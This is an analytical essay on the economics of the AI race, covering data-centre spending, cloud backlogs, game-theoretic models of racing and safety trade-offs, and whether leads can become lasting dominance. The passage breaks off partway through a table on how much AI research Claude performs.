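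A threat to a company's existing business can justify more spending. Suppose a company would gain $1 trillion by winning and lose $1 trillion of its current value by not winning. The difference between the two outcomes is $2 trillion, so $200 billion of spending breaks even if it raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points. A company with nothing to lose would need 20. Rich incumbents can therefore have good reason to outspend a newcomer even if they are less excited about the technology.

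Even a young AI company soon has revenue to protect. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic stopped training new models, it might lose much of that revenue to competitors within a year. The figure probably overstates the risk, because customers often switch to the newest model simply because it is available, and some would have stayed with the old one. Still, a company in this position has to keep spending to maintain its position, even if it has no hope of dominance.

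### How much do waiting customers explain?

The cloud companies have the best evidence that they already have customers. In the first quarter of 2026, according to City AM's *Big Tech results*, Google Cloud's revenue rose 63% from a year earlier to $20 billion, AWS's rose 28% to $37.6 billion and Microsoft Azure's rose 40%. Microsoft's AI products were bringing in revenue at a rate of $37 billion a year, more than double the rate a year before. By the third quarter, AWS's revenue had grown to $46.0 billion. A company with sales growing this fast would build data centres even if it had no expectation of superintelligence.

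Signed contracts support the same conclusion. At the end of 2025, Microsoft reported a backlog of $625 billion, AWS $244 billion and Google Cloud $240 billion, about $1.1 trillion in total. That was more than three times the $337 billion the three parent companies spent on capex that year, and the backlog had grown quickly. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a backlog is revenue that arrives over several years and also has to cover electricity and staff, and some of it is for ordinary cloud services.

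Customers were also waiting for capacity. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2025 that the company had been short of capacity for several quarters and expected to stay short until at least the middle of 2026. In January she said that Azure, which had just grown 39%, would have grown more than 40% if it had received all the AI chips Microsoft installed in the previous six months, some of which went to the company's own products and research. She also said that customers had already contracted for many of the chips Microsoft was buying, for most of the chips' useful lives. If those customers pay, revenue contracted before Microsoft switches the chips on will cover much of their cost.

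But a large part of the backlog comes from other companies in the race. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's backlog at the end of 2025, or roughly $280 billion. AWS and Google Cloud also had large contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft is building for a customer with a signed contract, but OpenAI signed because it hopes to win a new market. If that hope fades, OpenAI may be unable to pay, leaving Microsoft with a bad debt. Contracts like these shift risk from the company that owns the data centre to the company that rents it, but some of that risk returns to the owner if the tenant fails.

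Microsoft's backlog also grew only about 8% in the first nine months of 2026, from $625 billion to $677 billion, even though the company was spending far more on capex than a year earlier. Growth was slow partly because Microsoft was delivering on old contracts, which removes them from the backlog. The slowdown doesn't prove that demand is weakening, but the backlog alone can't explain why capex has risen so much faster.

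Meta is the clearest case of a company spending without customers already waiting, because in April 2026 it had no cloud business to rent out what it built. Both Meta and Alphabet raised their spending plans with their first-quarter results that month. City AM reported that Alphabet's shares rose more than 6% after hours, while Meta's fell more than 5% and were down about 10% the next day. Meta's revenue had grown faster than Alphabet's, at 33% against 22%, but investors seem to have been more willing to accept higher spending from Alphabet because it could show cloud sales.

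One day of trading is weak evidence, and Meta's shares had risen about 24% over the previous month, so they had further to fall. Meta also uses AI to choose which advertisements to show, so some of its spending already earns money. An analyst at Hargreaves Lansdown thought the market had overlooked this.

Demand from waiting customers therefore explains much of the spending at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, though less than their backlogs suggest. It explains less of the spending at Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic have fast-growing sales, but they have signed for much more compute than their present customers need, and only the expectation of a far larger market can justify the extra compute.

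### Is this Pascal's wager?

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a sensible person should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist. Belief requires little sacrifice and the possible reward is infinite, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs the sacrifice. Likewise, if V in the spending rule is infinite, any increase in the chance of winning, however small, justifies any amount of spending.

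In *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, the economics writer Smith (2026) accuses some people at OpenAI of reasoning this way. He had asked several current and former employees about the company's high running costs and growing competition, and they told him that neither mattered because OpenAI would reach AGI first. Some believers in this idea, as he understood them, imagined AGI as a godlike machine that would appear suddenly and win everything for its owner, even if a rival were only a day behind. He calls this reasoning Pascal's wager rather than a business model.

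Smith's evidence is a couple of private conversations, so we can learn little from it about how OpenAI sets its budget. He himself doubts that investors such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft are counting on owning part of a machine god. Nvidia also has a simpler reason to invest, because OpenAI buys its chips.

A very large but finite prize could also justify enormous spending for a tiny increase in the chance of winning. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. Suppose the winner took 5% of it as profit, or $6 trillion a year, and investors valued the company at 20 times that profit, or $120 trillion. Spending $200 billion would break even if it raised the chance of winning by about one sixth of a percentage point, a difference too small for anyone to estimate. The same reasoning would justify the spending for every other developer, though they can't all come first, and each one's added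 chance shrinks if its rivals spend as much.

Companies do limit their spending, which they wouldn't do if they believed the prize was literally infinite. In early 2025, Microsoft slowed or paused some data-centre projects, including a $1 billion one in Ohio. OpenAI later gave investors a spending figure well below the $1.4 trillion of commitments that Altman had announced, partly because the new figure covered a shorter period. Zuckerberg's promise to slow new building if superintelligence is late would also limit spending, provided he keeps it.

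Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for restraint. He has mocked rivals' spending as "YOLOing", slang for reckless risk-taking, according to Big Technology. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he explained that a developer must order compute long before it knows its revenue. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion a year of compute and its revenue came in at $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. That shortfall is $200 billion, the same sum that Zuckerberg called unfortunate. Meta's operations brought in about $116 billion of cash in 2025, so it could recover from such a loss in a few years, but Anthropic could not.

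A company that goes bankrupt in a bad year gets no later chance to win, so it should refuse some bets that pay off on average. The spending rule doesn't account for this, because it treats any bet that pays off on average as good. A huge prize strengthens the case for caution, because a bankrupt company can't collect it.

Anthropic's contracts reflect some of this caution. Yeni Şafak put the company's firm commitments since late 2025, which it must pay however its business does, at $417 billion or more. The newspaper also reported that contracts Anthropic can cancel or has only planned would nearly double that total. Anthropic could drop much of this additional spending if demand disappoints, but the firm commitments alone equal about five years of revenue at October's run rate.

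The limits also change, mostly upwards. Meta has twice raised the bottom of its spending range for 2026, and Anthropic's reported commitments rose by 74% in about two months. When Microsoft cut its forecast in October, it blamed late deliveries and kept its plans. These companies seem to spend as much as they can finance or get built, rather than calculating when another dollar is no longer worth spending. None of them spends without limit, so Smith's objection is wrong as a description of what they do. It is harder to answer as a criticism of their reasons, because none has published an estimate of what dominance would be worth or how much its spending improves its chances of achieving it.

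## How rivalry raises spending and risk

A company's chance of winning depends on its rivals' spending as well as its own. If Meta and Alphabet each add the same number of data centres, both spend more and neither improves its odds against the other. A spending rule for a single firm can't show how much they will all end up spending, because each firm's spending changes how much the others should spend. Economists use game theory for such problems, setting out what each firm can do and what it would earn, then looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no firm would gain by changing alone.

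### A contest for one prize

In the simplest model, each firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending. Gordon Tullock introduced it in 1980 in a study of how people compete for political favours. If the prize is worth V, a firm that spends x while its rivals together spend Y expects to gain:

V × x / (x + Y) − x

An extra dollar raises the firm's chance of winning by Y / (x + Y)². The firm keeps adding money until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar:

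V × Y / (x + Y)² = 1

If there are n equal firms, they all spend the same amount, so Y is (n − 1)x. Solving for x gives:

x = (n − 1)V / n²

Together the firms spend (n − 1)V / n, and each expects to gain V / n². The table shows the results in trillions of dollars for a prize of $10 trillion.

| Number of firms | Each spends | All spend | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
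| 5 | 1.6 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 |

With five firms competing for a $10 trillion prize, each spends $1.6 trillion for a one-in-five chance of winning. That chance is worth $2 trillion on average, so each firm's expected gain is $0.4 trillion. Together the firms spend $8 trillion, and four of the five lose their $1.6 trillion.

All five firms would be better off if they all spent less. If each cut its budget by 90%, to $0.16 trillion, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning and would expect to gain $1.84 trillion. But any one of them could then spend $1.89 trillion against the others' combined $0.64 trillion, win about 75% of the time and expect to gain $5.6 trillion. The cuts would last only if something stopped the firms from raising their spending again.

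In the model, firms recover none of what they spend. Suppose instead that the equipment earns back half its cost whoever wins. Each dollar spent then costs a firm only 50 cents, so each of the five firms spends $3.2 trillion. Each firm's net cost is still $1.6 trillion, and its expected gain is still $0.4 trillion. Equipment that earns back part of its cost therefore raises spending without raising the firms' expected profit.

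A firm may spend less when its rivals spend more. If the other four firms raised their combined budgets from $6.4 trillion to $7.4 trillion, the fifth firm's best reply would be to cut its own from $1.6 trillion to about $1.2 trillion, because each dollar would buy a smaller share. The contest can therefore explain why spending is high, but it doesn't easily explain why Alphabet and Meta both raised their spending plans in April 2026. That both did so suggests that something changed for both companies, such as the size of the prize they expected, the number of customers or the price of chips.

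Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, gives another explanation for heavy spending. If an AI model's earnings rise exponentially with its skill, each improvement is worth more than the last, and in many versions of Kuhle's economic model a firm invests until it can't borrow any more. Kuhle points to Google, which planned $185 billion of capital expenditure for 2026 after cash flow of $165 billion the year before. The weak point is the exponential relationship, which Kuhle takes from wage data and applies to AI by analogy.

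### Trading safety for speed

Money is the only thing the firms choose in a Tullock contest. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had the competitors choose how careful to be. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the model as follows:

- Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
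- Each team picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
- If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every loser gets 1 − e.
- If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

Enmity (e) ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks losing is as bad as disaster.

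Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. It prefers to lose as long as:

s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore picks safety of Δ / e, the highest level that doesn't tempt the runner-up to undercut it, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as e. When Δ is smaller than e, the leader takes more risk the closer the runner-up is. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.2, and disaster follows 80% of the time. With the same lead, the risk falls to 60% at enmity of 0.5 and to zero at enmity of 0.2.

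This is why the number of teams matters. With n teams, the average gap between the best team and the next is μ / (n + 1), so the race is usually closer when there are more teams. The table gives the average risk of disaster from the formula in Bova and colleagues. When μ is low, teams differ little in skill, so cutting safety is a more effective way to win.

| Skill range (μ) | Enmity (e) | Two teams | Five teams |
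|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 83% | 92% |

Nobody has measured μ or e for the AI industry, so these percentages aren't forecasts. But in the top half of the table, five teams with enmity of 0.5 are about as dangerous as two teams with enmity of 1, so halving enmity can reduce the risk about as much as removing three of the five teams.

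*Racing to the precipice* also finds that risk rises when teams know more about each other, a result its abstract describes as surprising. In the model, teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, choose safety of μ / (ne), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 50%, compared with 67% when they know every team's capability. Risk is higher in the second case because a team that knows it is just behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory with a small cut in safety, while the same cut only slightly improves the chances of a team that doesn't know how close its rival is.

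Teams in the model choose only once, with no chance to react. The model also assumes that compute is free and that safety work always slows teams down. If careful work also made a product more reliable and attracted customers, safety would conflict less with competition.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

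### Going first when everyone shares the disaster

Economists studied timing long before AI, mostly in races for patents. Around 1980, Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz modeled how the number of firms related to the intensity and speed of research when each firm made a single investment choice. In later models, which Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace in *Racing to Ruin*, firms could observe one another's progress. They cover rivals who leapfrog each other and laggards who become discouraged because the leader can respond to anything they do. This later work includes a 1983 paper by Fudenberg and three colleagues.

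A race would cost less overall if companies that fell behind got discouraged and spent less. AI companies show little sign of this yet. SpaceX, for example, entered late but still plans to raise its spending sharply in 2027.

Uncertainty can also slow a race. An irreversible investment is worth delaying if the investor will soon know more, and Weeds showed in 2002 that two rivals may both hold back for this reason, each matching the other's pace. People usually think a possible catastrophe should strengthen the case for waiting.

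Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it doesn't if the catastrophe hits everyone. In his model, one of two players deploys AGI first, at a cost of I. With probability p the AI is safe and the prize is V, of which the other player gets a share S. Otherwise both players suffer a loss of D. Their expected payoffs are:

First: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Second: SpV − (1 − p)D

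The expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines. It drops out when a player compares them, and going first is better whenever:

(1 − 2S)pV > I

Suppose the prize is $3 trillion, deployment costs $1 trillion, a disaster would cost each player $20 trillion, and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. The second player gets none of the prize. The first player expects to lose $2.6 trillion and the second expects to lose $4 trillion, so each would rather go first even though both expect a loss. If a disaster cost each player $40 trillion, the expected losses would be $6.6 trillion and $8 trillion, and going first would still be better by $1.4 trillion.

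In this example, a player wants to go first once the prize passes $1.25 trillion, but going first makes money only if the prize is above $6.25 trillion. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". Its lower and upper ends are:

I / ((1 − 2S)p) and (I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − S)p)

A bigger disaster raises only the upper end, so the region widens. If the loser gets nothing, the region exists for any positive D. If the loser gets a share below one half, D must exceed SI / ((1 − 2S)(1 − p)). (Tan prints a different condition, but it doesn't follow from his two thresholds.)

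Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive if its enemy doesn't either, so the damage a nuclear war would do is only a reason not to strike first. But an AI developer that holds back can still be harmed by its rival's mistakes.

The argument is correct for the choice between going first and going second, but it leaves out the possibility that both players wait. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time. If a joint delay raised the chance of safety from 0.8 to 0.9, the first player's expected loss in the example would fall from $2.6 trillion to $0.3 trillion, and the second player's from $4 trillion to $2 trillion. Both gains would be larger for a larger D. The size of the disaster is irrelevant only if each player is sure that the other will deploy at once.

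Fear of disaster can also speed developers up if they disagree about who is safer. Suppose a developer thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75. By going first, it would expect to cut the chance of a $20 trillion loss by five percentage points, which is worth $1 trillion to it. That covers the cost of deployment, so it would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. If two developers both think this way, both speed up, and at least one of them is wrong about being safer.

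### When firms can watch and answer one another

In two papers, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study whether firms can wait together. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger depends on how far the leading firm has gone, and it ends when both have stopped. The firms keep earning profits from what they have already built.

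A firm in this model weighs the percentage gain in profits from another month of progress against the chance that the progress ends everything. If the gain is 5%, the firm goes on at a 3% risk but stops at a 7% risk. Rivalry increases the profit gain, because progress also takes market share from the other firm. Suppose a month's progress adds 3% to the value of the technology and another 5% by winning share from an equal rival. Firms may then go on until the monthly risk reaches 8%, whereas without the rivalry they would stop at 3%.

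Fudenberg and Koh prove that the firms go no further than that if each sees immediately when the other stops and both know that the other is rational. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will notice. With nobody left to race, the rival no longer gains enough from progress to justify the risk, so it stops too. The firms also never stop earlier than a monopolist would. But if the risk never grows as large as the gain from progress, there is no upper limit and they can race forever.

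This result is weaker if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops loses market share until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, though there are still others in which both firms stop. If the delay is short enough, and some further conditions on profits and risk hold, the firms race past the earlier limit only briefly, if at all.

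Distrust between firms does more damage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops racing, whatever the danger. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop or keep racing. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

In the paper's worked example, racing is the only outcome when each firm gives the other less than about a 5% to 12% chance of being rational. The exact figure depends on how fast news travels. If each gives the other a 50% chance and news takes two units of time on average, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. But the example assumes a danger so severe that the rate of disaster is twice the rate at which progress raises profits. Firms facing a milder danger would have less reason to stop.

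At some levels of trust, learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can make firms less likely to stop themselves. A firm that expects to find out quickly loses little by racing on until it has proof that its rival has stopped, but if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

This seems to clash with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 model, in which knowledge always looks dangerous. The difference comes from what the firms learn and whether they can act on it. In the 2013 model, a team learns how close its rival is and then makes its only choice. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that its rival has stopped and can stop as well. Publishing benchmark scores shows rivals how close a firm is, while letting outsiders verify that a training run has ended shows rivals that the firm has stopped.

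*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the strong assumption that stopping is permanent. In its model, each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1 at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. There is danger only when the leading firm is ahead of safety research.

Two more numbers matter. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. The danger of racing, summed up as a single constant rate h, then decides what can happen when firms respond to the current state of the race:

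- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms level with safety can't keep pace with it forever.
- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium and racing all the time is not.

When risk is low, a firm earns more if both firms race than if it keeps pace, and it earns at least as much racing alone as it does when both race. When risk is high, the leader benefits from slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

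In the middle range, the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and h = 0.9. If two level firms both pace permanently, each gets 0.4 per unit of current profit, 16% more than the 0.345 each gets if both race. But a leader that slows down alone against a rival that always races gets 0.340, about 1.5% less than it would get by racing, so it keeps racing.

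More danger makes cooperation easier in this model, the opposite of what happens in Tan's. Faster safety research and more patient firms also help. But if the firms are already too far ahead of safety, they keep racing because they would lose more than they gain by waiting for it to catch up.

Firms can also hide their progress. While a new model is still unreleased, a firm can exceed a shared pace without its rival noticing. If safety advances at half the top speed, a firm that races in secret for six months gains three months on its rival. Pacing lasts at high risk and fails at low risk, however long the delay before release. In part of the middle range, it lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased models.

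### How well the assumptions fit the industry

So far, the AI race doesn't look like a contest for a single prize. OpenAI and Anthropic both have large revenues, and Amazon and Microsoft earn money from a developer's success without owning the best model. Spending in the contest depends on the gap between winning and losing. If the $10 trillion divides into $6 trillion for the winner and $1 trillion for each of the other four firms, the gap is $5 trillion. Each firm then spends $0.8 trillion instead of $1.6 trillion, and its expected gain triples to $1.2 trillion.

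Sharing the prize also reduces the danger in the other models. In Tan's example, the loser would need 44% of the prize before competition stopped forcing deployment earlier than is best for the two players combined. Bova and colleagues study a pledge to give away part of any enormous profit, which makes losing less painful and so works like lower enmity. They find that firms gain most from the pledge when the race is most dangerous, provided that everyone joins. But if recursive self-improvement gave one developer a lead that nobody could close, the assumption of a single prize and the most worrying results would become realistic.

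The firms also differ in how large a loss they could survive and in how much winning is worth to them. If one firm values winning at $2 trillion and the other at $1 trillion, they spend $444 billion and $222 billion in the contest, for a total of $667 billion. Two firms that each valued winning at $1.5 trillion would spend a total of $750 billion. Inequality therefore lowers total spending a little, and in *Racing to the Precipice* it also lowers the danger if it gives the leader a larger lead. Greg Brockman describes leading developers that stay roughly level, with compute deciding the winner, which is the most dangerous case in that model.

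Access to finance also limits the contest. None of the companies could raise $1.6 trillion today for a bet it would probably lose. If lenders set the limit, as in Kuhle's model, interest rates and share prices will predict spending better than the size of the prize. The contest model would fail altogether if revenue from ordinary customers covered the cost of the data centres.

Companies can reverse some of their moves. A company can pause a training run, rent out servers or slow construction, as Microsoft did in 2025. It can't take back a model whose parameters it has published or recover the money it spent on chips. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* describes training decisions better than a theory in which stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can restart, the limit in *Racing to Ruin* no longer holds. The threat to restart could keep firms racing past that limit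 or persuade them to stop earlier.

Pre-emption models assume an even less reversible event, a single deployment that decides the race. Developers have instead released one model after another, and Anthropic has earned most of its revenue from recent ones. A developer that got ahead has usually stayed ahead for only a few months. Tan's model would apply only to a release that ended the competition, so it fails if this pattern continues.

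Extinction would harm everyone equally, but smaller disasters would harm some companies more than others. A developer whose model shut down a power grid would face lawsuits, regulators and lost customers, while its rivals might gain some of those customers. In Tan's example, if the firm that caused the disaster lost $5 trillion more than its rival, the prize needed to tempt it into going first would double, from $1.25 trillion to $2.5 trillion. Tan expects limited disasters won't slow the race because the winner would still take everything. That conclusion seems too strong when the damage falls mainly on the firm responsible.

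The result would change again if the technology stayed dangerous after firms stopped, the case Fudenberg and Koh consider. Stopping would then save a firm only from further increases in risk. A high but steady risk therefore can't stop the race, and a higher background risk prolongs it because firms have less future to protect.

The papers on racing and cooperation also deal with two firms, while the AI race has at least five large American developers and several Chinese ones. The argument about stopping in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms if they learn of each other's actions immediately and trust each other fully. When trust is incomplete, having more rivals makes it less likely that all of them will stop. If a developer thinks each of four rivals has a 90% chance of stopping when it does, the chance that all four will stop is only 66%.

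Both papers assume that firms know how the danger grows and agree about it, but AI developers neither know nor agree. Suppose the next month of progress would raise profits by 6%, and one developer puts the risk of disaster at 8% while another puts it at 4%. The first developer wants both to stop. The second has a sound reason to continue, given its estimate. Better monitoring would show that the second hasn't stopped, but it wouldn't settle their disagreement about the risk.

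## Whether a lead can become lasting dominance

Developers that disagree about the risk may still agree about what the winner would gain, and in most models of the race, the winner keeps that gain. Lasting dominance is a lead that rivals cannot close by spending more or by copying. If no company can get such a lead, most of the data centres will have to pay for themselves through ordinary sales.

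A leader might stay ahead because it has far more compute than anyone else, because its customers find it hard to leave, or because it controls the products through which people reach AI. Its users might also supply data that rivals lack, or its models might speed up its own research. So far, leads have been short and rivals have copied advances quickly. Automated research is the main reason to think this could change.

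### How long leaders have stayed ahead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, and the median lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest of these later leads, at 98 days.

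A company can lead for much longer than seven weeks, because that figure is for individual models and a company keeps its lead when its new model overtakes its old one. Based on the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's models led from 10 June to 18 November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then led for 23 days, the only time OpenAI was behind that year. OpenAI's models led again from 11 December until the data end in June 2026.

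OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scored 161.3 on the index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 less than seven weeks later. The index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the difference equals about a week of progress. It is also well within the margin of error, which spans more than ten points for each score. Which company had the better model in June 2026 can't be determined from these scores, but neither had a large lead among released models.

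### Copying and falling prices

Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, show how quickly others catch up. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best model of any kind by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The four-month figure treats an open model as having caught up once the older model it is compared with is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months.

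GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 152.7, slightly below the 153.4 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached seven months earlier. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading developers don't always release their best models.

A company can make money from a model in the roughly six months before free alternatives catch up. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than about six months old.

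Old capabilities also get cheaper quickly. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, using a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model to a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a company could match a $1 billion training run for about $37 million three years later, even if chips got no cheaper.

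Grogan concludes from this kind of evidence that large-scale training gives no lasting advantage. His main example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. That figure understates DeepSeek's spending because it leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024. If DeepSeek's ratio was similar, its total cost was nearer $60 million.

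Followers can copy cheaply, as Grogan says, since even $60 million is little compared with what the leaders spend. But falling prices mainly destroy the value of last year's model. Big Technology reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects prices to keep falling in the long run while the best models remain the most expensive.

### What more compute buys

Staying at the front is expensive. According to estimates Grogan collected, training cost about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $4–5 million for GPT-3, $60–100 million for GPT-4 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Few newcomers can afford that, let alone the experiments, which cost much more.

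For compute to produce lasting dominance, one company would need much more of it than its rivals, and the extra compute would have to keep leading to better models. Data-centre ownership is concentrated. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta probably account for more than half of worldwide data-centre spending in 2026, based on their own plans and Bank of America's estimate of the global total, even allowing for warehouses and other unrelated capex. But these four companies compete with one another and rent capacity to one another's rivals.

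Extra compute also gives a company only a modest lead. By the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's index score, or less than four months of progress at the recent pace. Ten times the compute adds 15 points, a lead of one year. A company would therefore have to maintain a huge advantage to stay far ahead through training compute alone. The calculation leaves out the experiments that extra compute makes possible, so the real benefit may be larger.

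Revenue growth gives the leaders a better chance of paying for a lasting advantage. Anthropic's revenue run rate at the end of October 2026 was equivalent to $6.75 billion a month, 83% above its monthly average for January to September. According to an estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year. But several companies are growing fast at once, which suggests a market with a few large sellers rather than a single winner.

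### Customers, distribution and data

Switching costs protect a leader only if they exceed what customers would gain from a rival's better or cheaper model. At present, switching is often easy. The large cloud companies sell competing models, so a business can change models without changing its supplier.

Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, expects businesses to use the most powerful models to manage and review work and cheaper models to do most of it, according to Big Technology. A customer that already divides its work this way can replace one model without rebuilding everything. Levie also thinks profit could move from the models to the applications built on them. Box sells such applications, so he has an interest in that outcome.

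Switching developers would become harder if models learned on the job, because a customer that left would lose what its model had learned about the business. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, which tests this ability by having models repeatedly play a complex board game. As of July, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that they learn from experience. This kind of lock-in seems unlikely to protect any developer yet, although a board game is very different from office work.

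Control of distribution helps a company if people accept the model built into a product they already use. Google can put Gemini into search and Android phones, and Microsoft can put AI into Office. This would bring dominance only if users stuck with the default even when a rival's model was clearly better. OpenAI reached about a billion ChatGPT users without owning a phone operating system or a major search engine, so being the default isn't decisive. It probably matters more when the best models are as close in quality as they were in June 2026, because users have less reason to look elsewhere.

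Governments can also stop a company from distributing its models. In 2026 the US government made Anthropic temporarily withdraw Fable 5. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, warned at Big Technology's conference that such restrictions could push American companies towards cheaper Chinese models.

A leader could gain an advantage from its users' data, which rivals can't download. Grogan points out that developers train mostly on public text, which any rival can collect, and thinks any data advantage lies in what a company learns while serving customers. That advantage would last only if usage data improved models faster than it went out of date, and if rivals couldn't buy or generate equally good data.

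### When a small lead grows

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, build an economic model in which leads can either fade or grow. Customers choose among developers by capability and price. At equal prices, a developer with capability K gets this share of the market:

share = K^2.5 / (sum of K^2.5 for all developers)

If four equal developers each have 25% of the market and one improves its model by 10%, its share rises to 29.7% and each of the others' shares falls to 23.4%. The other models work as well as before but bring in less money, so a rival's progress lowers the value of a company's own model.

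Zhang and Zhang write the yearly loss in a model's value as:

loss = 8% + d × g + 0.6 × gap

The 8% is ordinary wear on equipment, g is the yearly progress of the whole field (10% in the baseline), and d measures how strongly that progress makes existing models obsolete. The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's capability to the company's own. If the leader is 50% more capable, the gap adds about 24 percentage points to the yearly loss. The leader has no gap, but it still loses value if it stops improving.

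The paper doesn't make clear how much a leader that stops research loses each year. It gives d as about 2.8 in one place, which implies a yearly loss of 36%, and as 1.5 in another, which implies 23%. It also reports that such a leader falls from 25% of the market to almost nothing in three years, but a loss of 23% a year would leave the leader with about 12%.

A "data flywheel" pushes in the other direction. A better model attracts more users, their use produces more data, and the data make the next model better. The outcome depends on the ratio of how efficiently a developer learns from use to how quickly the data go out of date. In the simulations, one of four developers starts with 10% more data than the others. If the ratio is below about 1.5, this advantage fades and the four end up with equal market shares, but above that the advantage grows until one developer has nearly the whole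 market.

Nobody has measured this ratio. Zhang and Zhang set it at 1.2 in their baseline to keep it below the threshold. Only their simulations support the figure of 1.5 for that threshold, because their formula for it gives a different result. When a developer's data stock is steady, new data exactly replace old data, so the ratio cancels out of the formula. With the baseline numbers, the formula then predicts that small leads always grow, but in the simulations they fade.

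A permanent advantage in research has a stronger effect than a head start in data. In another simulation, one developer permanently raises its research investment by the equivalent of 50%, and it takes nearly the whole market within five years. Its rivals' models lose more than 40% of their value a year, and the rivals would have to spend about 70% more on research to keep their market share.

| Conditions in the model | What happens to a lead |
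|---|---|
| Equal research, data ratio below about 1.5 | It fades |
| Equal research, data ratio above about 1.5 | It grows towards monopoly |
| One developer is permanently better at research | That developer wins, even in the baseline |
| The leader stops investing | It disappears |

Leads in AI have been short since 2024. Developers copy published methods, hire one another's staff and can train models on a rival's outputs, so none has kept a research advantage for long. Automated research could provide a lasting advantage if only one developer had it.

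### How far AI already does AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* measures how much work Claude does inside the company. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Lines attributed to Claude |
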